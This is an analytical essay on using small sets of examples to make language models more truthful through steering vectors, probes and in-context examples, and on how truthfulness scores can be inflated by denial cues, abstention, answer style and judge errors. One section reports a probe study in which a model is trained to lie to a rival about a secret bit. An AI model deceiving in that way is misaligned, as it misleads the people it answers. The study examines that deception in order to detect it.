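Suppose someone collects ten questions like "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", where every true answer begins with "No" and every false one with "Yes". Suppose also that the model's activations contain one number for truth and another for denial. The truth number is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The denial number is d for a denial and −d for an assertion, so d measures how strongly the model represents denial compared with truth.

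The average true answer is then (1, d) and the average false answer is (−1, −d). The difference of averages gives the steering vector

v = (1, d) − (−1, −d) = (2, 2d)

If d is 1, the vector encodes denial exactly as much as truth.

Now someone asks the steered model "Do bees make honey?" The true answer, "Yes", has the activation (1, −d), and the false answer, "No", has (−1, d). As a simple model of steering, assume that adding v favours each answer in proportion to its dot product with v. The net push toward the true answer is

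v · (1, −d) − v · (−1, d) = 4 − 4d²

For the question about knuckles, the same calculation gives 4 + 4d².

| Strength of denial, d | Push toward truth, knuckles | Push toward truth, honey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 13 | −5 |

At d = 1, steering has no effect on the question about honey, and at higher values of d it favours the false answer. But the giveaway makes the vector work better on questions like those it came from. A developer who tested only on the source task would see a large gain and might choose this vector over one that encoded truth alone.

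Replacing five of the ten questions with ones whose true answer is "yes" would fix the problem. Each group would then contain as many denials as assertions, the denial numbers would average zero, and the vector would be (2, 0). Replacing only two would help, but the vector would be (2, 1.2d), which still favours "No" on the honey question when d is 1.5.

Real activations are more complicated than two numbers, and TruthfulQA's true answers often, but not always, deny a myth. The same arithmetic applies to any other feature that separates the groups. If the true answers contain more hedging, the vector will encode hedging, and a steered model may give vague answers to questions it could answer correctly. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of how models that read images handle ambiguous questions, warns that the paired answers in its training data may differ in length and wording, so the difference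 between their activations may capture those features as well as the intended behaviour.

### A vector that learned one answer

A logic experiment shows something close to the denial example in real models. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered "entailment" every time, so it was right only when the statement followed.

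The researchers subtracted the model's average activation on its failures from the average on its successes. The resulting vector mostly encoded the choice of label rather than correct reasoning, because all the successes were on one kind of problem and all the failures on the other.

Steering only on contradiction problems raised accuracy from zero to 100%. Steering on entailment problems as well lowered accuracy on those from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model called 298 of the 500 statements contradictions. On three other benchmarks, adding a fixed amount to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering had its full effect when applied only at the final label, and no effect when applied while the model wrote out its reasoning.

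The strength of the steering may explain part of the damage. According to the paper's text, no strength fixed the contradiction problems without harming performance on the others, but one of its tables lists 100% accuracy on the whole source benchmark at several lower strengths. If the table is right, weaker steering would have avoided the collapse on this benchmark, though the vector would still have encoded a label.

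Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing a vector on related problems that the model already solves. For a truth vector, these would be questions that the model correctly answers "yes". This needs no new kind of annotation, and a sharp drop in accuracy would reveal the denial problem. They also suggest balancing the successes and failures by label, or removing the part of the vector that points toward the label's own tokens. They don't test any of these ideas on truthfulness, or on giveaways such as hedging and length.

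### Why more tests on the same task don't help

If truth and a giveaway agree on every example, no analysis of those examples can separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give always match.

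A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds, but it shows that the information was available to a probe.

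In another part of the study, two probes each sorted conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Probes that perform equally well on the source task can therefore behave in opposite ways elsewhere. The game is artificial, since the prompt states the bit outright and the model answers with a single character. The same problem still applies to a reference set of denials, where only counterexamples can show what the vector has captured.

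### Wrong labels in a steering set

Wrong labels affect a difference of averages in a predictable way. Let m be the average difference between a true answer and a false one, as before. If an annotator swaps the labels in a share ε of the pairs, those pairs contribute −m on average, and the expected vector becomes

(1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector by 40% but doesn't change its direction. A developer who tunes the strength can make up for this by adding a larger multiple of the vector.

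Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found this pattern in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built vectors for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, from 800 training pairs each, and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs. Swapping labels mainly shortened the vectors and barely changed their direction. Steering still worked well with 10–20% of the pairs corrupted but could get much worse beyond that. Replacing pairs with random strings of characters did even less harm.

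A set of ten is much more fragile, because random variation between pairs matters more as the vector gets shorter. By the approximation used earlier for clean labels, the cosine similarity between the estimated vector and m becomes

(1 − 2ε) / √((1 − 2ε)² + k/n)

where n is the number of pairs and k measures how widely single pairs scatter around the average. The table uses k = 10.

| Share of pairs swapped | 10 pairs | 800 pairs |
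|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.87 |

Swapping a fifth of the labels barely changes the vector's direction when there are 800 pairs, but it makes an already mediocre estimate poor when there are only ten. The robustness that Anderson and colleagues found is therefore little reassurance to someone with a very small set.

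The most damaging corruption tested replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. If the other behaviour's average difference is w, the expected vector is (1 − ε)m + εw, which points partly toward w. In many cases the steered model also showed more of the second behaviour. The same could happen with a truth set if some answers were labelled true because they were polite or agreed with the user. An averaging method designed to resist outliers removed much of the damage, but it was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar directions. It would not help if the same superficial cue gave away the label in every pair, since there would be no outliers to remove.

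*Steer2Edit* (2026), which uses a steering vector to decide how to edit a model's weights, includes a rare test of truthfulness labels. Two AI judges labelled the same 408 examples and agreed on 83.8% of them. TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.1% with one judge's labels and to 50.6% with the other's. The two results differ by about ten questions out of 409, which could easily be chance.

So the method still worked when judges disagreed on a sixth of the labels, at least on its source task and in one model. The judges probably disagreed mostly on borderline answers, whose activations may lie between the two groups. Marking clear falsehoods as true could do more harm.

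### False examples in a prompt

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt barely lowered accuracy on classification tasks, which suggested that models use examples mainly to learn the format. But Yoo and colleagues showed the same year that correct labels matter in some conditions, and Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models could follow flipped labels that smaller ones ignored. Halawi and colleagues, also in 2023, traced some of the harm from false examples to late layers that copy a misleading label.

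Errors that all point the same way do more harm than random ones because they give the model an alternative rule to learn. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested this on classification tasks by relabelling part of a pool of examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the errors were random and by 7.0 when each was a plausible alternative. In a separate test, pointing all the wrong labels at one rival answer lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than spreading them out did.

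Mistakes in a truth set will often be the more harmful kind. Someone who marks a myth as true probably does so because it is convincing, and the model may already lean toward it for the same reason.

Wrong labels can also hurt a model much more than correct ones help it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested two small models, Zamba2 and Mamba2, which make little or no use of the attention mechanism found in most language models. They improved only slightly with correctly labeled examples, but did much worse when all the examples were wrong.

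An experiment with false theories is more relevant to truthfulness. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts about 700 false theories in subjects such as physics, biology and history. Each prompt stated a theory, gave several examples that followed it, and then asked a question about the real world. The prompts included hints, for instance that the theory was someone's personal idea, but didn't state that it was false.

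The researchers measured how often a model gave the real answer rather than the one the theory implied, leaving out cases where it gave neither. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of six recent models, at 55%. The other five scored between 14% and 45%, so they followed the false examples more often than they gave the real answer.

The examples reduced the share of real answers more than the statement of the theory did. In open Qwen3 models without chat training, removing the examples raised that share by 29.8 points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. Larger models did no better. From the smallest to the largest of these models, accuracy on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the share of real answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Being better at learning from examples may also make a model easier to mislead with false ones.

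These sets, in which every answer was false in a consistent way, show that a coherent error can override the answer a model would otherwise give. An annotator who relies on one unreliable source for a whole subject could introduce such an error. The sets don't show how much one mistake among ten true answers would matter.

### Ten correct answers that are all alike

Correctly labelled examples can still mislead a model if they all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions, each labelled "cat" or "dog", followed by a description of a dog. With mixed labels, six small base models (models without chat training) chose "dog" over "cat" 51–86% of the time. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", none of the six chose "dog" more than 12% of the time.

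Qwen3-8B, the largest of these models, was right 42% of the time when the examples had seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but never when all eight labels were "cat". Liu argues that models treat the labels in the examples as the list of permitted answers. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" a probability of less than 0.2%, even though none of the labels was another real animal.

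Ten denials in a prompt could do the same to the question about honey, even if every denial is true. The effect may be weaker in practice, because real answers are longer than a one-word label and most chatbots have had further training. Using the proper chat format with one chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reduced the gap between mixed and identical labels to 18 points.

Variety matters for activations too, as the probe trained on 41 datasets suggested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors steer more reliably when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, so dissimilar directions are a useful warning sign. But a shared giveaway can also make the differences similar. In the denial example, all ten pairs have the same difference, (2, 2d), so they would pass this check perfectly. Similarity is encouraging only if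 the pairs vary in topic, length and whether the true answer is "yes" or "no".

### Does careful selection beat a random draw?

The best controlled comparison of selected and random examples tests refusal and jailbreaks, not truthfulness. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built vectors from 128 requests that a model refused and 128 that it answered. They used Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have the same base, but only Tülu's fine-tuning data is public.

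They expected a vector to work best if its examples came from the model's own fine-tuning data. To find such examples without access to that data, they scored each example in a pool by how likely the model was to have seen it in training, and kept the top 128 of each kind. They compared the results with those from ten random draws of the same size from the same pool.

The scores below combine the share of harmful requests that the steered model agreed to answer with the share of harmless requests that it refused. A request counted if any steering strength in the tested range changed the model's response, so a vector at one fixed strength would score lower.

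| Source of the 128 + 128 examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Worst single dataset | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Random draws from the pool, average | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Random draws from the pool, range | 0.949–0.981 | 0.929–0.965 |
| Selected from the pool, range across methods | 0.974–0.979 | 0.489–0.885 |

On Tülu, selecting examples gained about a point over the average random draw, but some random draws did better than every selected set. On Llama, every selected set did worse than every random one, and the examples with the lowest scores steered better than those with the highest. The paper's explanation is that selection reduced the contrast between refusals and answers. A sensible-looking rule for choosing examples can therefore do much worse than choosing at random, so a developer would need to test the resulting vector.

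On Tülu, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the selection of examples. The best and worst datasets differed by 0.26 on Tülu and 0.29 on Llama, and their ranking was almost the same for both models. Data from Tülu's training mixture was better on average than outside data for both models. As far as anyone knows, Llama was never trained on that mixture, so this result weakens the theory that examples work better when they come from a model's own training data. The datasets in the mixture may just contain clearer examples.

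If truth vectors behave similarly, someone with limited time should compare a few sources before trying to pick the best examples within one. A random draw of ten would be much less dependable than these draws, though. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about 3.6 times as large with ten examples as with 128.

### The first hundred items

For RAD, Nguyen and colleagues took the first 100 items of each training set. This avoids suspicion that they picked examples that gave good results, but it could limit variety if a dataset is in a meaningful order. TruthfulQA's published file groups many questions by category, so unless the researchers shuffled it, the first 100 may cover only a few of its 38 categories.

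They also report no test with wrong labels, so RAD's sensitivity to them is unknown. Its similarity threshold can exclude text with different wording, but not a false answer with similar wording. But RAD might tolerate mistakes unusually well, since it doesn't store the annotated words.

Two small additions to the existing tests would measure this. One is to replace 10, 20 and 30 of the 100 answers with false ones and see how quickly the gain disappears. The other is to draw several random sets of 100 and see how much the result depends on the particular items that came first. Both would be most useful on a second task where the true answers include as many assertions as denials.

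## Can a truthfulness score rise without the model becoming more truthful?

A truthfulness score can rise because a model declines more questions, writes in a style the judge scores higher, responds to a cue in the answer options, or repeats answers from its training data. Details of the evaluation can also change the score. Between the two versions of the RAD paper, the same unsteered model's informativeness score fell by 10.3 points under the same judge, while the method's reported gains for that model were only 1.2–2.3 points on T*I, the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness.

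### How T*I treats "I don't know"

In a hypothetical example, four models each answer 100 questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every false answer is informative and every uninformative answer is a harmless "I don't know".

| Model | True and informative | False | "I don't know" | Truthful | Informative | T*I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
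| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 56% |

All four models give 50 useful true answers. A and B have the same T*I, although A gives four times as many false answers. C scores lowest even though it gives no false answers. If C replaced half of its "I don't know" answers with false ones, its answers would match D's, which score highest.

Let c be the share of answers that are true and informative, f the share that are false, and a the share that decline. Then

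T*I = (1 − f)(1 − a) = c + f · a

The score therefore exceeds the share of useful true answers by f · a, which grows when a model both errs and declines.

CAAD, the first version of RAD, raised Qwen2.5-7B's truthful rate on TruthfulQA from 60.2% to 67.0% but lowered its informative rate from 95.7% to 88.5%. T*I rose by 1.7 points. Under the same simplifying assumption, the share of useful true answers fell from 55.9% to 55.5%, so the whole gain in T*I came from f · a. Steering seems to have turned about 28 false answers into uninformative ones. Some users would welcome that, but the model wasn't right more often. By the same calculation, the share of useful true answers rose by 4.9 points for the 3B model and 6.6 for the 14B one, so abstention doesn't explain their gains.

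### Picking the right answer without seeing the question

Several of the steering and detection studies scored models on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. The original version has one true answer and several false ones, many of which are paraphrases of each other. If the options are "You'll get arthritis", "Your joints become arthritic" and "Nothing in particular happens", the first two mean the same thing, so the only true answer must be the third. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

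In response, the benchmark's creators released a version with one true and one false option, similar in format and length where possible. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) argues that older results are probably still valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer lists. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have done better with the longer lists.

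Guessing is easier with two options, which weakens that argument. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If a shortcut doubled its success on the five-option guesses, it would score 76%, still below its two-option score. A better defence is that the original scoring method computes each option's probability separately, so the model never compares the options. Many steering studies use scores of this kind. But a model that favours a certain style of answer could still score higher.

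The two-option version has its own style cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on half of the pairs without their questions picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of this accuracy may reflect knowledge, since a statement such as "Human blood is blue" is recognisably false without a question.

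The classifier in *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses only six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its vocabulary is. Without any knowledge of the facts, it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When the count of negations was removed, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

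According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Suppose a model had been guessing on every pair where only one answer opens with a negation. If steering made it always choose that answer, its accuracy on the whole benchmark would rise by 9.5 points, half the difference between 25 and 6, without any better grasp of the facts. That is as large as many gains reported in steering studies.

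Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the cues, which left 476 of 790. The six-feature classifier fell to 52.2%, but the ranking of 14 open models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.915). The cues therefore seem to have little effect on comparisons between ordinary models.

These features can do much more damage when researchers use TruthfulQA as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the full and cleaned versions of TruthfulQA, then tested them on 131 new questions about misconceptions where the false answer had the features typical of a true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full version, which is far worse than guessing, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Five of the nine kinds of classifier improved significantly with the cleaned version. The study didn't test steering vectors,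 but its results make it more plausible that a reference set from TruthfulQA teaches a model to deny claims as well as to be truthful.

Some other benchmarks have stronger cues. In HaluEval's question-answering data, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so a detector could do very well by measuring length. The same six features give an AUROC of 0.973 on this data.

### Questions the model may have seen

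TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021. Evans, Chua and Lin note that developers may aim for a good score on it, or on questions it inspired, when training chat models. If a model had memorised the answers, it would score higher both with and without steering, so memorisation wouldn't necessarily affect the gain from steering.

Memorised benchmark answers could raise the score of a method like RAD. If a model has memorised some TruthfulQA answers but doesn't reliably give them, logits recorded from other TruthfulQA answers might bring them out, because the wording is similar. The gain would look like truthfulness on TruthfulQA but disappear on other tasks. Nobody seems to have checked for this, though a researcher could do so by writing new questions about myths and keeping them private.

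Comparing scores on public and private questions can also show that leakage is not a problem. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has both kinds. Across 86 models, scores were on average only 0.2 points lower on the public set than on the private set. TruthfulQA has no comparable private set.

### How far to trust the judge

When a model writes its own answers, another model usually grades them. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on human verdicts to do this, and it graded 90–96% of answers correctly for models left out of its training data. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave general-purpose models the benchmark's reference answers and had them grade truthfulness.

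A judge model grades much more accurately when it has a reference answer, at least in mathematics. Chandak and colleagues graded answers to hard mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-7B, one of RAD's test models. They measured how well each grading method agreed with a rule-based check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a judge with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A multiple-choice version of the test scored only 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for problems it failed when it had to write the answer. Mathematical answers are easier to compare than sentences about myths, so a judge's agreement on TruthfulQA could well be lower.

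The judge that grades informativeness for RAD is given some worked examples, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. The informativeness half of T*I therefore relies on grading without a reference, which is less dependable than grading with one.

A judge's mistakes do most harm when steering changes how often they occur. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones. If 60% of a model's answers are true, the measured rate is

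0.95 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 61%

If steering made the false answers sound more assured and the judge accepted 15% of them, the measured rate would rise two points to 63%, although the model would be no more truthful. RAD's gain is about that size. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, its scores would slightly understate any real improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues print some graded answers, and several of the verdicts look wrong:

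- Asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, the unsteered model named the inner white membrane and the seeds, and the judge marked this false. With examples in the prompt, the model named the inner white ribs and the seeds, and the judge marked it true.
- In a spreadsheet task, the judge accepted RAD's formula, which uses an operator called ISIN that Google Sheets doesn't have. It rejected a working formula from the model prompted with examples.
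- On whether human blood is ever a color other than red, the judge accepted "always red" from the steered model. It rejected an answer that mentioned exceptions in rare genetic disorders, although methaemoglobinaemia can turn blood brown.
- In a list of achievements by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, the judge accepted all five of the steered model's claims. One credits him with helping to design ECDSA, a signature scheme that Scott Vanstone proposed, and another with a "DJB compression algorithm" that doesn't seem to exist.

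The unsteered list about Bernstein also contained the compression algorithm, and the judge marked it true there too. With these verdicts corrected, the steered list has at most three true claims and the unsteered list has two, so steering's lead shrinks from two claims to at most one. A few printed examples can't establish the judge's error rate, but someone could estimate it by checking a hundred verdicts by hand.

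### One unsteered model, three sets of scores

Both versions of the paper report Qwen2.5-7B's results on 417 TruthfulQA questions with greedy decoding. The first used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The second used a Cohere model for its main results and repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the gain in T*I under the same conditions, from CAAD in the first row and RAD in the others.

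| Version and judge | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | T*I (%) | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Gemini | 60.2 | 95.7 | 57.6 | +1.7 |
| Revised, Gemini | 63.8 | 85.4 | 54.5 | +1.2 |
| Revised, Cohere | 58.8 | 89.0 | 52.3 | +2.3 |

The model gave about 43 fewer informative answers and 15 more truthful ones in the second row than in the first. T*I fell by 3.1 points, more than the method gained under any of the three conditions.

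The judge's printed instructions are the same in both versions, but the prompt that produced the answers changed its labels from "Question:" and "Answer:" to "Q:" and "A:". The shorter labels might encourage short, quiz-style answers, which would be true more often and informative less often. If so, a trivial edit to the prompt had much the same effect as steering had in the first version, where CAAD also raised truthfulness and lowered informativeness. Different software settings or an unannounced update to Gemini could also explain the change in scores. Running the old and new prompts side by side with the same judge would help show whether the labels caused it.

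The two judges in the revised version also disagree. Gemini marked about 21 more of the unsteered answers as truthful than Cohere did, and about 15 fewer as informative. If the difference were constant, it would cancel out when comparing RAD with greedy decoding. Both judges did find a gain from RAD, which counts in its favour, but the gain was only about half as large under Gemini.

The first version also has inconsistent results for CAAD's main test on Qwen2.5-7B, which it reports in two tables, apparently with the same settings. One table gives a truthful rate of 67.0% and an informative rate of 88.5%, while the other gives 68.1% and 87.1%. The combined score, T*I, is 59.3% in both, so the difference isn't visible from that score alone.

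Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes a launch post that first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later gave a different figure. OpenAI told the magazine that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. If a method improves a score by only one or two points, researchers need repeated runs to show that the gain exceeds this variation, and enough questions to rule out sampling error.

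### Guessing in the models of late 2026

AA-Omniscience avoids the main problem with T*I by scoring knowledge and guessing separately. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer earns nothing (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Under this rule, models A to D in the earlier example would score 10, 40, 50 and 25, so model C, which gives no false answers, would come first.

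The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Among leading models in late 2026, this ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis's results page, and the second from its November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

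A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%, and in September the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, had the highest accuracy at 79% and the highest net score at 67, but these figures imply that it guessed wrong on about 12% of the questions, or around 57% of those it didn't get right.

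Developers have changed this rate far more than any small reference set has. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. A year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. Artificial Analysis revised its questions between those two results, but that is unlikely to explain an 84-point drop.

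Examples that encourage abstention can do almost nothing for a model that already declines nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. They can help more if the model guesses on half of those questions, but only if it doesn't also start declining questions it would have got right.

### Do results from small models still apply?

The two RAD papers tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, all well behind the leading models of 2026. CAAD raised T*I on TruthfulQA, the source task, by 3.6 points for the 3B model, 1.7 for the 7B and 5.6 for the 14B, so the benefit didn't shrink steadily with size. When the TruthfulQA answers were used to steer biographies, the 14B model was the only one that didn't improve. Transfer may weaken as models grow, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

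Current models may benefit less. Evans, Chua and Lin report that the most capable models now tend to score highest on TruthfulQA, the opposite of the pattern in 2021. Chat models also do much better than base models with similar general ability, which suggests that developers' training has made them more truthful. If that training already discourages popular myths, a hundred more examples that do the same may change little.

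Steering could also recover more facts in larger models. They store more, and leading models still failed to recall a quarter or more of their stored facts when they answered without reasoning. But many current models write long reasoning before they answer, which probably recovers some of those facts without steering. The reasoning also gives a method like RAD thousands more tokens to alter, and nobody has measured whether the method's small errors would accumulate.

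No published study seems to have tested RAD, or a truth vector from a few dozen examples, on a leading model of 2026. The closest test is by Casademunt and colleagues, who tried a prompt with 16 TruthfulQA answers on censored models as large as Qwen3.5-397B. Random chat also helped in that study, so its results are weak evidence that true examples correct ordinary mistakes.

Researchers could run a better test on large open-weight models, whose logits and activations they can read. They could steer a model with ten, a hundred and a thousand TruthfulQA answers, testing it each time on AA-Omniscience's public questions. Counting correct, wrong and declined answers separately would show whether the examples had helped the model recall facts or only made it more cautious.
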